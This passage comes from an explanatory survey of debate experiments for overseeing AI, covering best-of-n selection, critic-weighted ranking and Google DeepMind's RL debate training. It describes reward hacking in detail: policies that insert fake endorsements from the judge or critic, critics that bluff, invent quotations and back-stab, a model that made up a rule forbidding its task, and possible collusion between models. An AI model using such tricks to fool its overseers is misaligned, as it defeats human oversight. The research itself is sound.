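To test this, the paper calculates the score of a random judge with the same acceptance rate. For the larger Qwen pairing, a random judge would score 0.498 at the debate rate and 0.487 at the consultancy rate, a difference that accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point gain. The paper also uses Youden's J, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is zero for any random judge. Debate still scored higher than consultancy in every combination that had improved. Plain accuracy rose too, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Claude and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing. These results largely resolve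 the objection about macro-F1, but they don't show how the game would work with real opponents.

Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they might understand each other unusually well or miss the same errors. The authors thought the second was more likely and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

### From labels to rewards

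These experiments measured how well judges grade answers that weren't optimized to fool them. Zhou's judge accepted many more wrong answers once the policy had trained against it. A judge with a critic could get worse in the same way if the policy learned to make mistakes that the critic doesn't notice. Elasky and colleagues don't claim that better labels at the start would produce a better policy.

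The critic could also behave differently if it were rewarded for winning. In these experiments it had no such reward, and its mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong answers. With one, it might invent errors, and rebuttals could then become useful. To test this, researchers would have to optimize the debaters to win, either by selecting the most convincing of many arguments or by training them.

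## Simulating training by selecting the most convincing answers

Selecting the most convincing of n answers, known as best-of-n sampling, takes much less compute than training a model to write convincing answers. Like training, it favours answers that score well, but, as Lambert points out, it leaves the model unchanged. If the answers a judge rates highest tend to be wrong, accuracy falls as n grows, and researchers can see this without a training run.

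Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n moves the policy only a short way from its starting point, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10. Reinforcement learning had to move the policy much further to get the same gain in true quality, and further again before quality fell. But when they plotted the true score against the score they were optimising, the two methods produced similar curves. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the scores and later reached a higher true score. Selection therefore predicts the direction training will take better than it predicts the final result.

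### The best-of-n formula

Researchers don't need to draw new answers for every value of n. They can generate a pool of N answers once, have the judge score them, and rank them from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). If they draw n answers at random from the pool, allowing repeats, the chance that the best one has rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The second removes the cases where every draw ranks below r.

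In a pool of 50, each answer has a 2% chance when n is 1. When n is 10, the top answer has an 18% chance, the top ten together have 89%, and the answer at rank 25 has about 0.03%. (*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses a version without repeats, which would give the top answer 20%.)

### Adding a critic to the selection

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, apply the formula to both players. Their study comes from the research group Arcadia Alignment. For each question, the procedure works as follows:

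1. The proposer writes N answers, and the critic writes M critiques of each.
2. The judge reads an answer with one of its critiques and gives a probability that the answer is correct. It does this for every pair.
3. For each answer, the formula gives every critique a weight. The ranking runs in reverse, so the most damaging critiques get the most weight, and a number m sets how strongly.
4. The weighted average of the judge's probabilities becomes the answer's value.
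5. The formula then ranks the answers by value and gives each a chance of selection, with n setting the pressure on the proposer.
6. The proposer's accuracy is the total chance of selecting a correct answer.

When m is 1, all critiques count equally, which represents a critic that is not trying to be more persuasive than usual. Rebuttals add another layer of the same kind.

Suppose the proposer writes three answers and the critic writes three critiques of each, so n and m are both 3 when the players optimise. The table gives invented scores from the judge.

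| | Convincing wrong answer | Plain correct answer | Clumsy wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no critique | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score after mildest critique | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score after middle critique | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Score after strongest critique | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Value with ordinary critic (m = 1) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Value with optimised critic (m = 3) | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
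| Chance of selection, no critic | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Chance of selection, either critic | 26% | 70% | 4% |

Picking an answer at random would be right 33% of the time. Picking the answer that the judge scores highest without help lowers accuracy to 26%, because the convincing wrong answer ranks first. When a critic helps the judge, the correct answer ranks first and accuracy rises to 70%.

The optimised critic widens the correct answer's lead from 0.10 to 0.24, but accuracy stays at 70% because the ranking is the same. A stronger critic can also cause a wrong answer to rank first. If the three critiques had left the correct answer at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, the last because the critique invented an error, its average of 0.53 would still rank it first. Against the optimised critic, its value would be 0.28, just behind the wrong answer's 0.29.

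### The experiment

Gould and colleagues used 28 questions whose answers a program can check, drawn from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in the Lean language) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). They chose questions that the main debater, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts. The main judge was a weaker open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no". Its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

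Gould and colleagues generated 50 answers per question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. Their critic had to argue that the answer was wrong regardless of its own assessment, unlike the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Khan and colleagues had also used best-of-n to strengthen debaters, but they measured the judge's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, whereas Gould and colleagues measured how often the selected answer was correct. A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful by this measure if it tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

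Without a critic, selecting more strongly for convincing answers to the programming problems raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Gao and colleagues had found this pattern with reward models. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval doesn't always make answers less accurate.

Adding a critic countered the decline. On the programming and Lean problems, the proposer won less often and was right more often. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and the puzzles but reduced it on Lean, where the proposer's win rate rose sharply. The study doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a proposer can insist that a lemma exists in Lean's library, and a judge that can't run Lean has no way to check.

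A debate also gives the judge text that took extra computation to write, so Gould and colleagues tried spending that computation on the answers instead. They let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean.

They repeated the experiment with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet got right only some of the time. The general pattern held.

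### Why a stronger critic added nothing measurable

Optimising the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference to average accuracy on any of the three tasks. Critic strength may still matter. As m grows, the result depends on fewer critiques from the pool, so the estimate becomes noisier just as any benefit should become larger. The questions may also have been too easy once a critic was present, leaving little room for improvement.

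Results differed between questions in ways the average does not show. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly by finding an input on which the program failed. Optimising the critic reduced accuracy on another problem, where even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample.

One of the problems that improved was to find the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point on N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) from a single sample. A weak critique tested several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula matched each time, which left the judge's score at 0.59. A strong critique tested two arms of length 1, for which the formula gives 6, and stated that the right answer was 4. The judge's score then fell to zero.

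The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and crossing to the other end takes four more steps on average. The critique was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong value, and the judge, which had no room to work out the answer, accepted the argument. An equally specific but false counterexample to a correct program might have convinced the judge just as well.

A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests another reason for the null result. Extra critiques can help by averaging out the judge's reactions to individual critiques and by letting the critic pick the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, but picking the most damaging critique had very little effect except on programming problems with rebuttals. The "ordinary" critic in the main experiment already benefited from averaging, since each answer's value came from 50 critiques. A training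 run that shows the judge one critique per answer would have a much noisier signal.

In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using a frozen critic worked no better than having no critic, so developers can't assume that they can leave the critic untrained.

### What selection leaves out

Gould and colleagues argue that best-of-n selection has a larger effect than a single training step, which barely changes a model's behaviour. Selection raised win rates by more than 20 points and was strong enough to exploit the judge. This is their reply to the objection that best-of-n resembles only one training step, while real training takes many. They regard success under selection as necessary, but not sufficient, for a debate design to work in training.

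The judge also gives single-word verdicts, whereas in training a judge would normally reason first. Ranking 50 answers requires finely graded scores, and a reasoning judge sampled a few times produces many ties. When the researchers let the judge reason on the programming problems and sampled it eight times, the main change was higher accuracy without a critic. The debaters couldn't reason privately either, so critics often listed several nonexistent errors before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

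The most important part of training that selection leaves out is learning across questions. Selection treats each question separately and can only choose among answers the model already writes. If a trick for fooling the judge appears once in 1,000 answers, a pool of 50 will miss it 95% of the time. In training, a single lucky use of the trick can make it more common on every later question.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that a model's initial rate of hacking doesn't determine how soon hacking takes over. They recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with known loopholes, and some policies that rarely hacked at first adopted the exploit quickly. Their simulator lets the outcome on one problem change the predicted behaviour on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted when hacking would reach half of all attempts by a larger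 one, with a median error of about 11%. The loopholes were in an automatic scoring program, so these results don't show whether the simulator can predict how a policy will exploit a judge in debate. The simulator also has to be fitted to some real training runs.

### Adjusting the pressure in an image game

An August 2026 study returned to the 2018 image game, in which a weak judge sees only a small part of a picture. It used handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR10), plus a "whitened" version of each that removes the simplest statistical differences between classes. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed four of them to the judge, a small neural network. In consultancy, one agent names a class and chooses all four cells. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four to make the judge doubt the agent's class.

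A search program played both roles, and quantilizers controlled how hard it optimised. A quantilizer picks at random from the k best options. When k is 1, it always takes the best option, so optimisation is strongest. When k includes every option, the cells are random, and the agent names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

The table shows how often the agent named the right class when the judge had trained on random cells and was then frozen.

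| Images | No pressure | Consultancy, full pressure | Debate, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

Pressure made consultancy less accurate on all six sets of images, by as much as 22.8 points, while debate's accuracy changed little. But at its best setting, debate with equally strong players beat the no-pressure result by at most 2.9 points. The opponent mainly stopped the agent from using rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. As in Gould and colleagues' follow-up, much of the accuracy came from averaging a weak judge's verdicts. Averaging works here because random parts of an image usually point towards its true class, but random lines from a novel would rarely reveal its ending.

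Debate lost its advantage when the researchers then used the true labels to train the judge on the cells that the players chose. On MNIST, when the judge could see which class the agent had named, the agent was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 93.4% to 94.1% in two-turn debate. The researchers recommend training the judge in debate experiments, since otherwise debate may appear to work only because it protects the judge from its own flaws. This can help show why debate works, but it requires correct labels, which developers lack on the tasks where they most need debate.

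The slides *alignment workshop 2023* (2023) describe an earlier Anthropic experiment that trained a judge based on Claude 2 and optimised debaters against it with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78%, but both the judge and the debaters changed, so it is unclear from this figure which was responsible.

The image study also recommends letting both debaters propose the same answer. Forcing them to differ is easy with ten digits, but with free-form answers someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers differ in meaning. But debaters who have agreed in advance gain nothing from showing the judge good evidence. When both named a digit at the start and the judge saw only the cells, the judge identified about 58% of digits, no better than with random cells. When the opponent named its digit only after all the cells were visible, the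 judge's accuracy rose to 88% in the two-turn game, but the first debater's accuracy fell from 94% to 88%. The timing made almost no difference when the judge could see the digits both debaters had named.

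## Reinforcement learning against a critic: the Google DeepMind experiment

Some researchers have trained debaters directly, because best-of-n selection can't show what a model learns over thousands of updates. An early success was *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about short stories that the judge could read only in quoted excerpts. The model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained by debating itself.

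At each of its turns, the model wrote two speeches for the same answer. The researchers continued the debate from both speeches and recorded r, the judge's average final confidence in that answer. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs by making one more likely relative to the other. Ordinary DPO only takes account of which speech did better. Their version also used the size of the difference, and set the target preference for speech a over speech b at

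1 / (1 + e^(−7(r_a − r_b)))

If speech a leaves the judge 70% confident and speech b leaves it 50% confident, the target is about 80%. If the judge's confidence is 52% and 50%, the target is about 53%, so the model learns to treat the two speeches as nearly equal.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts but not on these debaters' speeches. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but their training did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training, while the trained consultants mostly repeated quotations they had already used.

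Direct replies added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% in debates and 75% in double consultancies, which have no replies. The researchers also assigned each debater its answer, so they could measure whether the judge picked the right answer, but not whether the model learned to give better answers itself.

### How the experiment worked

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether debate improves a model's own answers. The policy, the model being trained, was in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers trained on half of the problems and used the other half, the validation set, only to measure progress.

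The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems when it tried them itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The policy also had real room to improve, whereas Zhou had lowered his model's starting accuracy by switching off its reasoning.

The researchers compared four ways of producing the reward. In the baseline, the judge reads only the solution by Alice, the proposer. In a two-turn debate, it also reads a critique by Bob, and in a three-turn debate Alice adds a rebuttal. In the fourth version, a program replaces the judge and compares Alice's final answer with the answer key, which gives a rough ceiling for the other methods. In the other three versions, where the judge supplied the reward, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

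One policy plays both Alice and Bob, and the judge votes eight times. For each problem, the training software picks one turn at random. It generates any earlier turns once, then generates several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update.

Debate training is slower for two reasons. Bob's turns take up about half of each batch, so Alice gets half as much training per step as in the baseline. The researchers also cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its previous value to keep two-player training stable.

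### Tracking the judge's mistakes

Kenton and colleagues followed the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, a judge that accepts answers at random has an MCC of about 0, and a judge that is always wrong has an MCC of −1.

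Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. The table shows what could happen if the policy learned to write more convincingly without getting more answers right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 75) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | 10 | 22 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 80% | 96% |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 77% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The judge's accuracy drops by only 8 points because most of the answers are still correct, but its MCC falls by more than half. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it can reveal hacking by either player. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC during training.

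### How much accuracy improved

Under the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. Her accuracy on the validation problems rose at first and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
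| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Compared with rewarding Alice from the judge alone, adding a critic raises the peak by 2.11 points, and rewarding her from the answer key raises it by 4.67 points. Debate therefore recovers about 45% (2.11 / 4.67) of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

That percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. If that were the true ceiling, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

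The researchers don't know why the peak is higher. They hypothesize that Alice keeps learning mathematics for longer when the judge stays accurate, because persuasion takes longer to become the easier way to get reward.

### Why the plateau matters more than the peak

The researchers used the answer key to find each run's peak. A developer working on a task without an answer key would see only the reward, which keeps rising after the baseline's accuracy has begun to fall. They would not know when to stop, and the model would pass through the 72.6% in the table at some unknown point. With debate, accuracy levels off, so stopping late does much less harm. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important in practice than the 2-point gain.

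The researchers also checked whether the players had stopped learning, by playing Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and doing the same for Bob. They needed this test because Bob's win rate stays the same if both players improve at the same speed. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for about the first 40%, which is also when her accuracy levelled off. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. But Alice's accuracy levelled off below the ceiling set by the answer key, and the researchers can't explain why progress stopped there.

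### What the model learned without an opponent

In the baseline, Alice learned to write comments that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. She also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

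One problem from late in training involves a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile, to which the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always arrive next and be typed first. Only the set of letters from 1 to 7 still on the pile could then vary, so Alice answered 2^7, or 128.

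But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some of the other letters before letter 9 arrives. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. Alice padded her solution with invented reviews, including "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws," although Bob took no part in this version of the training. The real judge repeated her argument and accepted her answer.

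The prompts may have made this trick easier to find. They told Alice that an opponent called Bob would examine her work, and told the judge that Bob would win if she was wrong, even when there was no Bob. A model with different prompts might learn another trick. For instance, the model that Liu and colleagues trained made up a platform rule that forbade the task.

### What the critic learned

With a real Bob in the game, Alice did not develop the same hacking behaviours, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, and the judge found these criticisms convincing. He also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority.

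Some of Bob's critiques pointed the judge to a real error, as the method requires. In one problem, two expressions add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of their product. Alice found a lower limit for the first expression and calculated the product at that limit as about 15.86. Bob objected that the expression can never reach the limit, because the cubic equation behind her argument would then have only one real solution and the problem requires three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with him and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough to Alice's answer that a quick plausibility check would probably have missed the error.

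In another debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but Bob accused her of contradicting herself over the case where the first term is zero. The judge checked that case, found that she had handled it properly, and sided with her.

Bob's instructions made no difference to what he eventually learned. One prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, while the other told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice and never suggest that she was right. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end under either prompt, because he earned reward only when the judge voted against Alice.

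### The limit on the critic's length

All of these results depended on restricting Bob. In preliminary runs without restrictions, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the experiment that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This is probably because, if Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her correct and incorrect answers both earn close to zero, leaving almost no difference in reward for her to learn from.

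The remedy was to limit Bob's visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and Bob lost more reward the further he exceeded it. The limit did not apply to his private reasoning. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, Bob used bold text and more emphatic language and could occasionally dominate the game, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it. They attribute Bob's advantage to the order of play, since Alice has to write a solution that will survive whatever attack he chooses after reading it. Some of this advantage is useful because it pushes her to be convincing from the start. But it also rewards Bob for demanding in capital letters that the judge find a catastrophic flaw.

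The word limit may stop Bob from explaining a real error. He can point out a wrong sign in an equation in one sentence, but may need several paragraphs to explain a subtle gap in a long argument. If the judge doesn't understand the objection, it may accept the flawed solution and reward Alice for it. This could be a bigger problem for long pieces of work, such as an agent's changes to a large program, than for competition mathematics.

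Developers could spot the most extreme form of this failure without an answer key, because Bob would win almost every debate. Milder hacking would be harder to notice, because a critic that wins 40% of debates might be exposing real mistakes in 40% of solutions, or it might be winning many of those debates by fooling the judge.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers next weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. It could then rarely solve the problems itself and had to rely more on what the players wrote. With this judge, reward hacking emerged very quickly in the baseline. Two-turn debate was more resistant, and three-turn debate, where Alice replies to Bob, produced the highest judge MCC and the highest accuracy for Alice.

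The rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. Alice's accuracy in three-turn debate with the weakened judge almost matched her accuracy in two-turn debate with the normal one. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues think this suggests that how fast a judge's MCC declines may matter more than where it starts. A low starting level still slows learning.

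Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also found that rebuttals barely changed verdicts on existing answers, but cautioned that they might still be useful in training. The results with the weakened judge are evidence that rebuttals can help in training, at least when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't easily check the critic's claims.

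Bob bluffed boldly against this judge, making up quotations from Alice's solution, claiming that she had misread the problem and writing in capitals. His valid critiques mostly caught copying mistakes. When Alice was allowed a rebuttal, she responded with capitals and accusations of her own, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

In one debate, Alice had correctly found two numbers x and y for which x^y = y^x and y is three-quarters of x. Bob found no error but told the judge to look carefully at her calculus. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and explained what it was for, and the judge accepted her answer. The judge could write only 50 words, so without Alice's reply it would have had little chance to work out whether Bob's warning pointed to a real error.

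### Players told to mislead the judge

In another set of runs, Alice's prompt told her to solve each problem correctly in private and then write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Early on, she did give wrong answers, but often clumsily. Her visible solution sometimes included remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In one case, she showed that her method found no solution in the cases she had tried, then gave 1,024 as the answer anyway. After a long and confused check, the judge found that 1,024 fails the problem's conditions and ruled against her.

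During training, Alice gradually stopped following the prompt, and her accuracy rose to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt. The reward favored this because a correct solution convinces a reasonably accurate judge more reliably than a lie does. The same thing happened in the baseline, so the effect isn't specific to debate. Later, the baseline again began to hack the judge, while debate was more resistant.

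With the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict, which meant defending Alice's wrong answers and attacking her correct ones. Training never corrected his habit of inventing errors, partly because he received the same reward for a successful attack whether the answer was correct or wrong. The judge was less accurate than with an ordinary Bob, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much. Inaccurate verdicts can still improve a policy if correct answers win more often than wrong ones.

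Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test. A model that follows a misleading prompt is different from one that has learned to deceive and has its own reasons to continue. They also point out in their post that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before a model becomes misaligned, while each player still gains by exposing the other.

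### Persuasion carries over to new problems

A gap between training and validation rewards usually means that a model has learned something specific to its training set. This gap was much larger when the reward came from the answer key than when it came from the judge, with or without a critic. The smaller gap partly reflects how well tricks for earning reward from the judge generalise to new problems, so it is not necessarily a sign of better learning.

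The researchers repeated the training with only 20% of the problems. With the answer key, accuracy rose faster than before on the training problems but was lower on the validation problems. The baseline's rewards showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Kenton and colleagues conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics. Knowing how to count the orders of typed letters doesn't help with a problem about logarithms, but the model can add a made-up endorsement from the judge to its solution to either problem.

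This is their tentative explanation, and they are still investigating the gap. If they are right, removing most of the exploitable problems from a training set might not prevent hacking, because the policy could learn a trick from the few that remain and use it everywhere.

### Alternatives that did not work

The same researchers tried two other ways to make the baseline harder to hack. In the first, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and picked the one it considered better, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The policy hacked the judge even faster than in the baseline, although seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one might have exposed the wrong one's errors. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the comparison made training more efficient at pleasing the judge without making the judge any better at recognising correct answers.

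In the second, Alice had to divide her solution into short numbered steps so the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format took up capacity she needed for the mathematics.

They also tried debate with draws allowed and debate with a critic that didn't learn. The results were similar to or worse than the baseline's.

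### Teaching the critic with true answers

Bob's reward stopped improving fairly early, so the researchers tested whether he could have done better. They froze Alice, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to write her solutions, and trained only Bob, this time with the answer key. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when his reward depended on classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when it depended on persuading the frozen judge to give the correct verdict.

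Bob could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers, but had trouble conveying this to the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict. A critique lowers the reward for a wrong answer only if the judge understands and believes it, however certain Bob is that the answer is wrong.

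Bob's task was also harder than usual, because he had to defend Alice when she was right as well as attack her when she was wrong. In ordinary debate he only has to find faults, so the slow progress may not fully carry over.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob must be trained alongside Alice, because frozen critics failed. This seems to contradict the best-of-n experiment by Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, where a critic that was only prompted improved accuracy, and making the critic more persuasive did not measurably improve it further.

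Both results could arise because reinforcement learning lets the proposer learn what its particular critic tends to miss, while selection does not. If a frozen Bob never questions an answer that cites a well-known theorem, Alice can learn to cite one in every solution, and Bob becomes little more than a fixed part of the judge. If Bob were also learning, he would get more reward by checking the citation. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training a critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the untrained one.

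The critics may also have differed in ability. Arcadia Alignment's main critic was considerably stronger than its judge, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that a critic needs this advantage. DeepMind's judge could reason at length and at first solved slightly more problems than the policy. A frozen critic of similar ability might have had little to add, but this is a guess, because the DeepMind paper doesn't name the models it used as frozen critics.

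Another difference is that the best-of-n experiment averaged over 50 critiques of each solution, whereas DeepMind's judge saw one at a time. Taking eight votes from the judge reduced random variation in its verdicts, but not the variation from whether that critique happened to find the error.

Sharing one model between the two roles also complicates the comparison, because practice at finding mistakes as Bob might make the model better at mathematics as Alice. A separate frozen critic would remove both that practice and the adapting opponent. To find out which matters, researchers could train Bob as a separate model, so that Alice gets no practice as a critic but still faces an opponent who adapts.

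The evidence on frozen critics is also limited. The researchers mention them in a single sentence about preliminary experiments and give no accuracy figures. The claim that Bob has to learn is plausible, but establishing it would require repeating the comparison with a frozen critic that is clearly better than the judge.

### The limits of the experiment

The experiment trained only on mathematics problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble separating sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions of value or taste, which no fact can settle. They plan to test such tasks and suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. This measure would need care, because Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool a stronger judge that they had never trained against directly.

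Scoring only the final answer causes problems even in mathematics. When Bob exposes a gap in Alice's reasoning, the judge has to solve the problem to find out whether her answer is still right. Debate is supposed to spare a weak judge that work by narrowing the dispute to one small step. Neither a score for the final answer nor the answer key can detect solutions that reach the right result through bad reasoning.

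The judge and the policy came from the same family of models and had similar training data. A person or a trusted older model supervising a much more capable system might make different mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think their setup may still be realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, but the difference in ability was modest, with the judge solving about 67% of the problems and the best debate-trained policy about 75%.

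Training with debate also takes more compute, because it needs more steps to reach peak performance and the policy must generate at least one extra piece of text for each judged debate.

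## When the critic learns to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of their critic's speeches to stop it from winning almost every debate. A smaller experiment, posted as a research update in 2026, trained open-weight models in a similar game with a much looser limit. The critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers, but the proposer's answers kept improving.

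### Better answers, worse verdicts

Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, a model from Alibaba. The judge was Meta's much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition math problems. The researchers limited each piece of text a debater wrote to 768 tokens.

In the two-turn version, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. The four-turn version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic. The critic lost whatever the proposer gained. The researchers also trained a proposer with no opponent (consultancy), which they expected to do worst, and one rewarded from the answer key, which they expected to do best. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems, and 100 steps of the four-turn version cost about $250.

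The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate fell between consultancy and the answer key, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four methods' results were too close to distinguish, and that judge could already tell correct answers from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start.

After about 50 steps of four-turn debate, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct answers. The Qwen judge's accuracy declined in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

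Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. It complained, for instance, that one "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof", although MATH problems require only an answer, not a proof. In four-turn debates it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it "INCORRECT" in its last speech, a tactic the researchers called a back-stab.

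The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than the critic's behaviour. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had little left to learn on MATH, and they think this is why the researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to fit its reasoning within that limit.

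### Why the proposer can still improve

Training compares each of the proposer's answers only with its other answers to the same problem. Suppose the judge gives a correct answer 0.9 and a wrong one 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. If a harsher critic lowers the scores to 0.3 and 0.1, the average falls to 0.2 but the advantages stay the same, so the proposer receives the same update even though it now loses most of its debates.

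The argument also works for error rates. Let m be the share of correct answers that the judge rejects and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, a correct answer earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f, so the correct answer leads by

J = 1 − m − f

This is Youden's J, which Elasky and colleagues used to compare judges. If a is the share of correct answers, subtracting the average reward leaves an advantage of (1 − a)J for a correct answer and −aJ for a wrong one. A critic can therefore raise m without weakening the signal if it lowers f by as much. The table shows four invented critics facing a proposer that is right 80% of the time.

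| Critic | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 70% | 0.2 | 78% |
| Harsh towards everything | 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 42% |
| Wins nearly every debate | 2% | 2% | 0 | 21% |
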